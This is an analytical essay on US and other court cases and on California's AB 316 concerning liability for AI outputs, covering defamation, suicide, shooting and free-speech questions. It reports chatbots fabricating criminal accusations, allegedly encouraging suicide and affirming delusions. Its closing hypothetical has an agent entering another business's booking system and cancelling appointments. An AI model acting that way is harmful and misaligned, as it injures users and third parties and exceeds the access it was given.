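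The negligence ruling is the most relevant to the claim that developers cannot control their models' outputs. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She said Walters's theory would impose strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

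This is hard to fault as a reading of negligence law, since an error rate above zero does not by itself show a lack of care. But Cason did not decide whether strict liability would be a good policy for AI, and she did not say that developers are blameless whenever an error looks random. A plaintiff could still win under her test by identifying a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and OpenAI had not. The test therefore comes close to making developers responsible for exercising the control they can achieve.

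The test may be difficult to meet in practice. OpenAI cited a Georgia decision that the standard of care in defamation is, "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet it. Courts risk treating whatever the leading companies do as reasonable care, even if a better method is cheap and available.

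### What Walters leaves open

The case was a poor test because nobody was misled for long. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and the parties disputed whether he had ever believed it. Walters quoted testimony in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he had been "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". But Riehl could check the accusation more easily than most readers could, because he had a copy of the real complaint, knew Walters personally and could telephone the supposed plaintiff.

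Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, thinks the case is worth revisiting partly because of what it left unresolved. It doesn't show what would have happened if an employer had believed the chatbot and withdrawn a job offer, if the victim had been a private person who had to prove only negligence, or if someone had told OpenAI about the false statement before the lawsuit. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, because it came from a trial court in one Georgia county.

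A business may be better placed to show that people believed such a statement. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, which a solar-panel company with 200 employees brought in Minnesota in March 2025. The company complains of an AI-generated statement that it was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. Someone choosing an installer would have no reason to know that this was false, and might call another company.

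Many disputes will end without a ruling on these questions. Haynes Boone also reports that Microsoft had one claim sent to private arbitration, and that the activist Robby Starbuck settled a suit over another chatbot four months after filing.

### What disclaimers can do

The disclaimers helped OpenAI a good deal. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, attributes the result to these warnings and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

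Warnings deserve some weight because the meaning of words depends on their context. Courts have often held that phrases such as "we believe" signal an opinion or a guess, and OpenAI cited several of these cases. Walters replied that the speakers in those cases had hedged the particular statement at issue. ChatGPT's accusation was detailed and unqualified, and the hedge was a general notice elsewhere on the screen. He pointed out that in Georgia even calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway.

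Walters has the stronger argument when the warning is general. A notice that appears under every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt, and people use chatbots because most of the answers are good enough to act on. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open Riehl's link was far more useful because it concerned the document he was asking about. Cason relied on both kinds of warning and on Riehl's own experience, so her decision only weakly supports the view that a general warning alone is enough. Eric Goldman's blog observes that if it were enough, it would put an end to this kind of lawsuit.

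Disclaimers also bear on fault. OpenAI presented its warnings as evidence of care, while Walters presented them as proof that the company knew it was spreading falsehoods. A company can know that some of its chatbot's answers will be false and still be doing its best to reduce their number, but the warnings do not show whether OpenAI was doing so.

Disclaimers can also do little for the person the chatbot describes. A user who accepts the terms has at least had a chance to read them and decide whether to rely on the product, but someone who has never used ChatGPT has agreed to nothing and is hurt only if other people ignore the warning.

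### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Four place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, a claim that was also the subject of the suit he had settled. Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

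Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained before suing. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was giving out false information about him. A Google employee contacted him, and wrote two months later that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He posted again in February 2024. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before any of the 22 outputs were generated.

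In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), an opinion dated 24 July, the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the case raised "the specter of legal liability" for false statements by AI. The case does raise that possibility, but the decision settles very little.

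The reason is the standard the judge had to apply. On a motion to dismiss in Delaware, the court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and lets the case continue if success is "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than in federal courts. "The guidepost here is possibility," Adams wrote. The judge had not seen the two letters to Google's legal department. It was enough that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people might have failed to act when they could have.

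Google argued that its disclaimers would stop any reasonable person from believing the outputs and that they ruled out actual malice. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimers, and Google had not filed them as an exhibit. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting them as fact without the usual evidence. Adams declined because nothing showed what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. Google can raise the argument again when there is evidence about the disclaimers.

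The judge treated *Walters* in much the same way. Cason had ruled after discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, so she had unrebutted expert evidence and a full record of what Riehl had seen and thought, while Adams had only a complaint. Part of Cason's reasoning would not apply anyway, because Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The theories of fault also differed. Walters had argued that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes in general, whereas Starbuck said he had told Google about the problem and that Google had deliberately built its AI to defame him.

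As evidence of deliberate design, Starbuck cites answers from Google's AI. He says that, when asked, it described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and said it had given false statements about him to exactly 2,843,917 users. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the answer about bias, and that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe its figure for users. Adams conceded that the theory was "sensational" but would not assume either point in Google's favour before discovery. Calvert (2026) repeats the word "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

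Google will probably do better with this argument later. A chatbot generates statements about its own design the same way it generates statements about Starbuck, and a suspiciously precise figure is the sort of detail that models invent. But to make this argument, Google has to tell the court how readily its product makes false statements.

Starbuck still needs clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice, and he has to show that someone other than himself received the outputs. He says two people approached him about false claims they had seen, but his lawyer acknowledged that identifying those people might be a problem. Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory only for the purposes of this motion, so it may still dispute that later.

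### How notice changes a random error

Starbuck's letters could be important because of an argument OpenAI made in 2023. OpenAI said that actual malice depends on what the defendant knew about the specific statement, and that knowing a chatbot sometimes makes things up is not enough. A letter that identifies a false statement and explains why it is false gives the defendant that specific knowledge if the chatbot later repeats the statement.

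A complaint also gives the developer a specific error to test for. In the earlier example, where a model makes one false accusation in 10,000 answers, the developer could not say in advance who would be accused. Once a woman complains, staff can ask the model about her 1,000 times. If 300 of the answers accuse her of fraud, the error may still be rare across all users, but anyone who asks about her has a 30% chance of seeing it. After that test, the developer can no longer say that it had no way to foresee the accusation.

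Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series. Keene says that in May 2025 Google told users he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, though the claim did not appear there. According to his complaint, one of Google's AI Overviews, or search summaries, repeated the claim in June 2026, this time naming a town in North Carolina. He alleges that false claims continued into late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. These are only allegations, though a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed that month. If they are true, chance is a poor explanation for the same false claim appearing thirteen months apart.

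Starbuck's list is more mixed. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times in two weeks, but the shooting appears only once, at the end. A letter in August could have warned Google about the riot claim, but it is less clear that it could have done so for the false shooting claim, which Google's AI may not have generated by then.

If notice covers only the exact statement in the letter, a model that invents a new crime each time is legally safer for its developer than one that repeats the same false accusation. It would make more sense for a letter to put the developer on notice that the model's statements about this person are unreliable, at least where they concern crimes. A company that knew this and did nothing would have trouble arguing that it did not expect a new false accusation. No court has yet decided how specific the notice must be, and the answer may depend on what Starbuck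 wrote.

Notice does not prove that the developer could have fixed the problem. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed it, and Adams replied that no binding authority required Starbuck to do so at this stage. The question will be harder to avoid after discovery. Retraining a model to get one man's biography right might be slow or might not work. A company could instead block its product from answering questions about that man's criminal record. This fix is crude and might deprive users of true information about someone else with the same name, but it is available. A developer that says it cannot control what its model outputs about someone should have to explain why it did not at least do that.

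Walters argued that a chatbot company can't correct a false statement in a later chat the way a newspaper can print a retraction for the readers who saw the original story. He also argued that Riehl already knew the accusation was false by the time Walters heard about it. That is a fair excuse for not seeking a retraction in his own case. But most people complain mainly to stop the next user from seeing the same thing, and Walters complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had taken any steps to prevent that.

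A German court has gone further than the American ones. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies, and the linked sources did not support this. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter but received no adequate response. The court treated the overview as Google's own content because it rewrites what it finds, unlike a list of search results.

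An injunction orders a defendant to stop rather than to pay damages. In German law a claimant can generally get one without proving fault, so Google's care and state of mind mattered less than they would have in Georgia. Whether Google can control its outputs also becomes a practical matter, because it has to keep the false claims from reappearing. If it can't do that by improving the model, it may have to stop showing summaries for searches about these publishers.

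### Copied text

Randomness is an even worse explanation when a model reproduces someone else's text word for word. Suppose a model outputs 100 tokens of a song lyric exactly. If each correct token had a 66.5% probability, like the leading token in the earlier example, the chance of sampling all 100 would be about two in a billion billion. If each had a 99% probability, the chance would be about 37%. A long exact copy is therefore strong evidence that something had made those words very likely, even though sampling might decide whether the copy appears in a given response.

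The words might have become likely because the user supplied them. If a user pastes in a lyric and asks for it back, the developer can reasonably say that the copy came from the user. But if the user types only the song's title, the lyric came from the model's training or from a document that the software looked up. Both are the company's doing, even if the user asked for a copy.

The developer also has a better means of controlling exact copying than false statements. White told the Georgia court that checking the truth of every answer in real time was not feasible, which was at least plausible for an obscure claim about a living person. A program can catch an exact copy just by comparing the output with the protected text, which a songwriter or publisher can supply with the complaint.

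## Lawsuits over injury and death, and the free speech defence

In lawsuits over suicides and shootings, developers talk less about the randomness of their models than about the unpredictability of the people who use them. A false accusation or a copied lyric does its damage when someone reads it, but a suicide or shooting also requires a person to act, so developers can blame that person.

They can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. If a court agrees, it may dismiss a claim even against a careless company, whether or not the company could control the output. This defence is hard to combine with the claim that developers cannot control outputs, because one way to show that the output is speech is to show that the developer chose what it would express.

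### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with him by January and was helping him plan his death by April. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

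OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that, to the extent the death had any "cause", it was at least partly Raine's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company said that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth, and that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

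In this version of the uncontrollability claim, the user steered the model. The claim would work equally well for a program with no randomness. Its labels "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" conflict, because OpenAI banned requests for advice about self-harm and so must have expected some users to make them. Its warnings about false statements likewise showed that it expected those. Lawyers often plead every label that might fit, and a jury could accept "unauthorised" and reject "unforeseeable". But Raine's breach of a rule doesn't show what OpenAI could have done about it.

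The 1,275 mentions prove little by themselves, since a reply that gives a crisis line's number also mentions suicide. The 200 flags are more damaging, if the family can prove them. They would mean that OpenAI could have acted without predicting any output, by ending the conversations or asking an employee to read them. OpenAI can also change the replies themselves, and has published figures on how much retraining improved its models' answers to people in crisis.

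Longer conversations also carry more risk. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous, someone who received 1,000 replies could expect about ten dangerous ones and would have only a 1 in 23,000 chance of receiving none. Real replies are not independent, because the model takes earlier ones as input, so a conversation that has gone wrong may keep going wrong. Tests of single questions can make a failure look rare even when the heaviest users are almost certain to encounter it.

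### Gavalas v. Google

Google has come closer to using variability itself as a defence. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025. His family say its tone changed after he started using the voice version, Gemini Live, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports. His father's lawsuit, filed in March 2026, alleges that Gemini sent Gavalas on missions, including one to stage a "catastrophic accident", and then instructed him to kill himself. Google said it had designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect".

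That statement amounts to a claim that the error rate cannot reach zero. In May, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, made a more ambitious argument in a motion to dismiss the case. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises it as the claim that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability.

The argument has some force. Product liability law developed around products such as cars and water heaters, which an expert can take apart and compare with their design plans. Two Gemini users rarely have the same conversation, and nobody at Google approved the one that Gavalas had.

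But a product's design can be fixed even when its outputs vary. A slot machine's payout changes from one pull to the next, yet an inspector can still test whether it pays out as often as it should. Google can likewise run a version of Gemini through thousands of simulated conversations with a user who is becoming delusional, and count how often it affirms the delusions. If variation alone took a product outside this area of law, a manufacturer could escape liability by adding randomness to a predictable machine.

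Google also raised the First Amendment. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports a June reply, evidently in the same case, in which the plaintiffs argued that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that nobody has a right to sell a dangerous product "just because that product mimics human language". The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

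### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The first lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack alleges that the suspect, a student there, had asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports the claim that OpenAI should have included a way to alert someone that the police might need to step in. It also quotes a company spokesman, who said ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions" using widely available information and did not encourage anything illegal.

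OpenAI argued in court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

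Here OpenAI claims only that its customer was unpredictable. If the suspect got an accurate answer about when a building is busy, ChatGPT worked as OpenAI intended, and the answer would have been just as useful to him at temperature 0. The issue is whether OpenAI could have told him apart from other people who ask similar questions.

That is a hard problem when dangerous users are very rare. Suppose one user in ten million is planning a shooting, and a detector always catches that person but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every gunman. Calling the police about everyone flagged would do a good deal of harm, but the detector would be useless if the company ignored the flags.

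The strength of OpenAI's position therefore depends on what else the suspect typed. One question about crowds would give nobody a reason to worry. But a widow who is suing OpenAI says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. If the whole conversation made the plan obvious, "could not have known" might mean only that nobody was looking. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to protect its conduct.

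More claims have followed. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported in August that Reese Gourley, who survived the attack, had sued. OpenAI's terms of use give it little protection against claims by people like Gourley, because their own use of ChatGPT did not cause their injuries. As far as public reports show, the Florida court has not yet decided whether any of these suits can go ahead.

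### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the California lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one court. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, proceeding number 5431), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the suits concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and that the court found they raise common questions of law and fact.

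National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) takes the order as a sign that AI lawsuits have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation. That is true of how the courts will manage the cases, but the order doesn't indicate who will win. The words "product liability" in the proceeding's name describe only the plaintiffs' claims, and the court there appears not to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

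Coordinating the lawsuits could weaken the argument that a harmful conversation was unforeseeable. OpenAI can call one death extraordinary, but a judge who has a dozen similar conversations with the same model can ask whether they have the same cause. The plaintiffs can also share what they learn from OpenAI's internal tests. They will need the company's data to work out how often such failures happen, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong, and a dozen disasters could come from a frequent failure or from a very rare one in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

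Two lawsuits arose after a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the executor of Adams's estate sued in state court and that this case joined the coordinated ones. The suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court, where OpenAI failed to stop the case, and alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but his mother is not thought to have used it.

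In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The app and its ideas

The fullest ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from an earlier case against a different company, Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using its app, Character.AI, in April 2023 to chat with artificial characters, mostly ones imitating people from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a character he said he loved had asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer.

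In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), takes Garcia's allegations as true, as the Delaware court did with Starbuck's.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts have generally refused to apply product liability to ideas and words, and Conway cited decisions rejecting such claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games. But she also cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in how it worked, not about any idea it expressed.

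Conway drew the same line. Garcia could not use product liability to attack the ideas in her son's conversations, but she could use it for alleged defects in the app's design:

- It did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no way to report problems.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm".

This line makes the model's randomness nearly irrelevant to most of the list. An age check or a report button is ordinary software that works the same way every time, and the company could not say that sampling prevented it from adding one. A plaintiff who sues over these features avoids arguing over whether anyone can control what a language model writes.

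The drawback is that causation is harder to argue. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That was enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but Garcia would have needed evidence for it at trial. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, so an age check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. A check would have helped only if the company had also barred teenagers or given them a safer version. It would not have helped Gavalas, who was 36.

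A chatbot's mannerisms are harder to classify. Training a model to be affectionate or agreeable is a design decision, but nearly all of its effects reach the user as text. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois rejected an attempt to separate a video game's features from its content, and compared it to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers. The families of Raine and Gavalas complain largely about how the chatbots talked, so their product claims may depend on whether a judge treats a model's manner of speaking as design or as content.

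Garcia also had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Her lawyers first argued that controlling the app created that duty, but Conway found no authority for this. The judge instead applied a broader Florida rule, under which a duty arises when someone creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is "in a position to control the risk". She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public.

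This comes close to answering the uncontrollability claim. Under the Florida rule, the defendant has to be able to control the risk, and a company can always do that by not releasing the product, or by releasing it only to adults. Garcia's allegations about foresight were also unusually strong. Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and its employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The court decided only that, on the facts Garcia alleged, the company had a duty to reduce the risk or ensure there were sufficient precautions against it. The ruling does not establish that any precaution would have worked.

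### Who called the model unpredictable

On free speech, the two sides swapped their usual arguments. In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies said that courts have consistently dismissed claims that media companies' speech led a young person to suicide, on First Amendment grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a good deal of precedent for this. The company mainly argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

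Garcia's own lawyers argued that the model was uncontrollable. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) quotes their reply, in which they objected to extending free speech rights from "expressions of human volition" to "an unpredictable, non-determinative system". They said that humans cannot even examine many of the functions that create its outputs, "let alone control them", and that the outputs were therefore "probabilistic computations" and not speech. OpenAI's lawyers had used much the same language in *Walters* to question whether ChatGPT's output was a statement at all.

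Garcia's lawyers also disputed the argument about users. They said that a listener's right depends on a human speaker, and that nobody in the case had claimed the words as their own.

Conway accepted only part of this. She let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men barred by state law from buying its beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

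Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case on content moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. If the platform's owners instead ask an AI to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that a human has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example and was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage.

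Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group, supported the request in its brief, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (FIRE, 2025). FIRE argued that a language model's output is a joint expression by its developers and users, who do more than hand it a task. Developers choose the training material, reward some answers over others and adjust the model until it produces the outputs they want, and FIRE called these "indisputably expressive decisions". Users contribute by steering the conversation.

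FIRE's account of training is more accurate, and FIRE gives good reasons to worry about Conway's approach. If a model's output is never speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them leave facts out of history lessons. FIRE also argues that output that isn't speech cannot defame anyone, which would defeat lawsuits like those of Walters and Starbuck.

A lawsuit can continue even if the court recognises the output as speech. Defamation claims are about speech, and the First Amendment limits them without abolishing them. Garcia argued that if the outputs were speech, the court should apply a less demanding test than the company wanted, and that speech which furthers harmful conduct has no protection. Her complaints about age checks could survive whether or not a court treats the outputs as speech.

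### Authorship without control

A developer that adopted FIRE's argument would have difficulty also claiming that it could not control its model's outputs. Suppose OpenAI told a court that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own speech because its training choices shaped them. The Raines could answer that OpenAI had therefore chosen how ChatGPT would talk to an unhappy teenager. If OpenAI then said that nobody could have predicted or prevented those replies, the judge might question how they could be OpenAI's speech.

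A court would probably let the company raise both defences, since American federal rules allow a defendant to plead defences that contradict each other. The contradiction could still hurt the company at trial, where the same engineers might have to explain both how carefully they shaped the model's character and how little control they had over what it wrote.

The developer's best reply is that it can be an author without foreseeing every detail of its work. A composer might write 50 bars of music and have the players roll dice to decide their order. She is still the piece's author, though she cannot predict any performance. FIRE relies on a similar idea when it cites *Hurley*, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court treated a parade as its organisers' expression because choosing who takes part affects the message. A parade can be its organisers' expression even if they do not know what every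 marcher will shout.

The two claims are consistent if the developer says that it shaped the output distribution but did not choose the particular sentence. But a developer that takes credit for shaping what its model tends to say has admitted to the kind of control that matters most in negligence and product liability. Similarly, if one of the composer's bars is loud enough to damage people's hearing, she is responsible even though the dice selected it. The developer can still argue only that it could not predict the exact words.

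The developer could narrow its claim further by saying that it successfully chose the model's tone and opinions but tried and failed to stop the model from encouraging suicide. This is coherent and may often be true, because a developer can control some kinds of output much better than others. But then the reply the plaintiff is suing over expresses nothing the developer meant to say, and free speech protection for it would need some other basis.

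Character Technologies was shrewd to base its free speech defence on the rights of users. A reader can want access to a text whatever its author intended, so the company did not have to claim the characters' words as its own. It could also argue, as FIRE does, that users help to create the output. That argument fits well with blaming users for steering the model, though such blame is unattractive when the user is 14. The defence also requires a court to protect words that no human speaker intended. Conway looked for a human choice behind the output, and evidence of one would make it harder for the company to deny control.

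Plaintiffs have also been inconsistent about whether developers control their models. FIRE pointed out that Garcia alleged in her complaint that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters, while her lawyers told the judge that humans could not control the system. In Senate testimony that September, Garcia (2025) said that her son's death was "avoidable" and that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing".

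Her position is easier to repair than a developer's. On her account, speech requires a human who meant something by the words, whereas negligence requires only someone who could have reduced a risk. A dog's barking is not its owner's speech, but the owner still has to stop the dog from biting people. Her lawyers claimed too much. If nobody could control Character.AI at all, the company would not have been "in a position to control the risk", and under the Florida rule it would have owed her son no duty. Her lawyers needed to say only that nobody at the company had chosen those words for him, which could be true even if the company could have made them much less likely.

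## Agents that broke into outside systems, and the California law against blaming the AI

Developers usually blame the user when a chatbot's output leads to harm, but Air Canada seemed to blame the chatbot. The chatbot had given a passenger named Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, which held Air Canada responsible in February 2024.

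Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

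*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because nobody properly defended the idea that a chatbot can be responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's position, and the tribunal complained that the airline never explained why it thought it wasn't liable. Still, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the ruling in support of a bill to stop AI companies from making the same argument.

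### What AB 316 bars and what it keeps

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

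The law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The committee's staff thought this definition covered search engines, social media algorithms and the most advanced models. The law does not define "autonomously", so judges will have to decide whether the word covers a single bad answer from a chatbot or only an agent that acts by itself for hours.

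Another clause still allows a defendant to raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility among those who contributed to the harm, often in percentages. An AI presumably does not count as a "person or entity". If it did, a developer could get around the ban by asking the jury to assign 60% of the blame to its model.

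The clause is loosely worded, because disputing causation or foreseeability is not normally an affirmative defence. A strict reader might conclude that it protects only affirmative defences. The law firm Baker Botts reads it more naturally, to mean that the plaintiff must still prove both causation and foreseeability. On that reading, AB 316 does not create strict liability, and a company that tested its model carefully and kept records can still use that evidence to defend itself.

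Baker Botts also notes that the ban covers everyone in the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. A shop with no idea how its chatbot works cannot argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that the developer was at fault, since the developer is another "entity". The law may therefore lead more defendants to blame developers, who are usually best placed to change what the model tends to do.

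### The lobbying over the bill

The version of the bill that the committee considered in May 2025 contained the ban but not the clause that preserves other arguments. Two children's safety groups sponsored the bill, and trade unions, consumer groups and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers supported it. The sponsors mainly argued that companies that profit from AI should not escape liability by blaming "the intended autonomy of their own machines".

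The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, gave more reasons that September in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking the governor to sign it. An AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing. Developers who did not expect to pay for harm would also have less reason to be careful. The institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog. It also predicted fewer motions, appeals and disputes over documents, because companies could no longer spend years litigating whether they could blame the AI.

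The argument about compensation is sound, but the comparison with the dog supports only a modest law, because the owner in the example is negligent and the victim still has to prove it. The prediction about litigation seems optimistic, since a company can spend just as long arguing over whether the harm was foreseeable.

Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress said that it put "the cart before the horse" by restricting what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue, or how to divide responsibility among developers of general models, developers of applications built on them, and users. The group predicted a flood of lawsuits and less investment. TechNet objected that the ban would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk imposing strict liability.

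The committee's staff replied that the bill would not change the basis for liability. They said it would only remove "a theoretical defense that does not appear to have been used in California" and that would probably fail anyway. This answers Chamber of Progress well, since removing a defence that nobody seems to use is unlikely to cause many more lawsuits.

It is a poor answer to TechNet, because the staff's own analysis quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". If the bill had ruled out that argument, a developer might have lost a negligence case over a harm that no reasonable person would have expected, which would have been close to the strict liability TechNet feared.

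The final law gives TechNet most of what it wanted. TechNet had complained that the bill did not show how courts should deal with causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, and the added clause preserves arguments about all three. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, amendments in the state Senate removed the opposition, and the legislature then passed the bill unanimously. In this compromise, the bill's supporters gave up the one effect that would have seriously limited the uncontrollability claim, because a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did.

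### A forbidden argument and a permitted one

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages appointments, and a dental clinic uses it. The agent gets into another clinic's booking system and cancels 300 appointments. The second clinic sues the developer in California.

AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the agent acted on its own when it cancelled the appointments, and that the agent therefore caused the loss and the developer did not.

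The developer may instead answer: "Before release, we ran 200,000 trials in which the agent could have changed another business's records, and it never did. No reasonable developer would have expected this."

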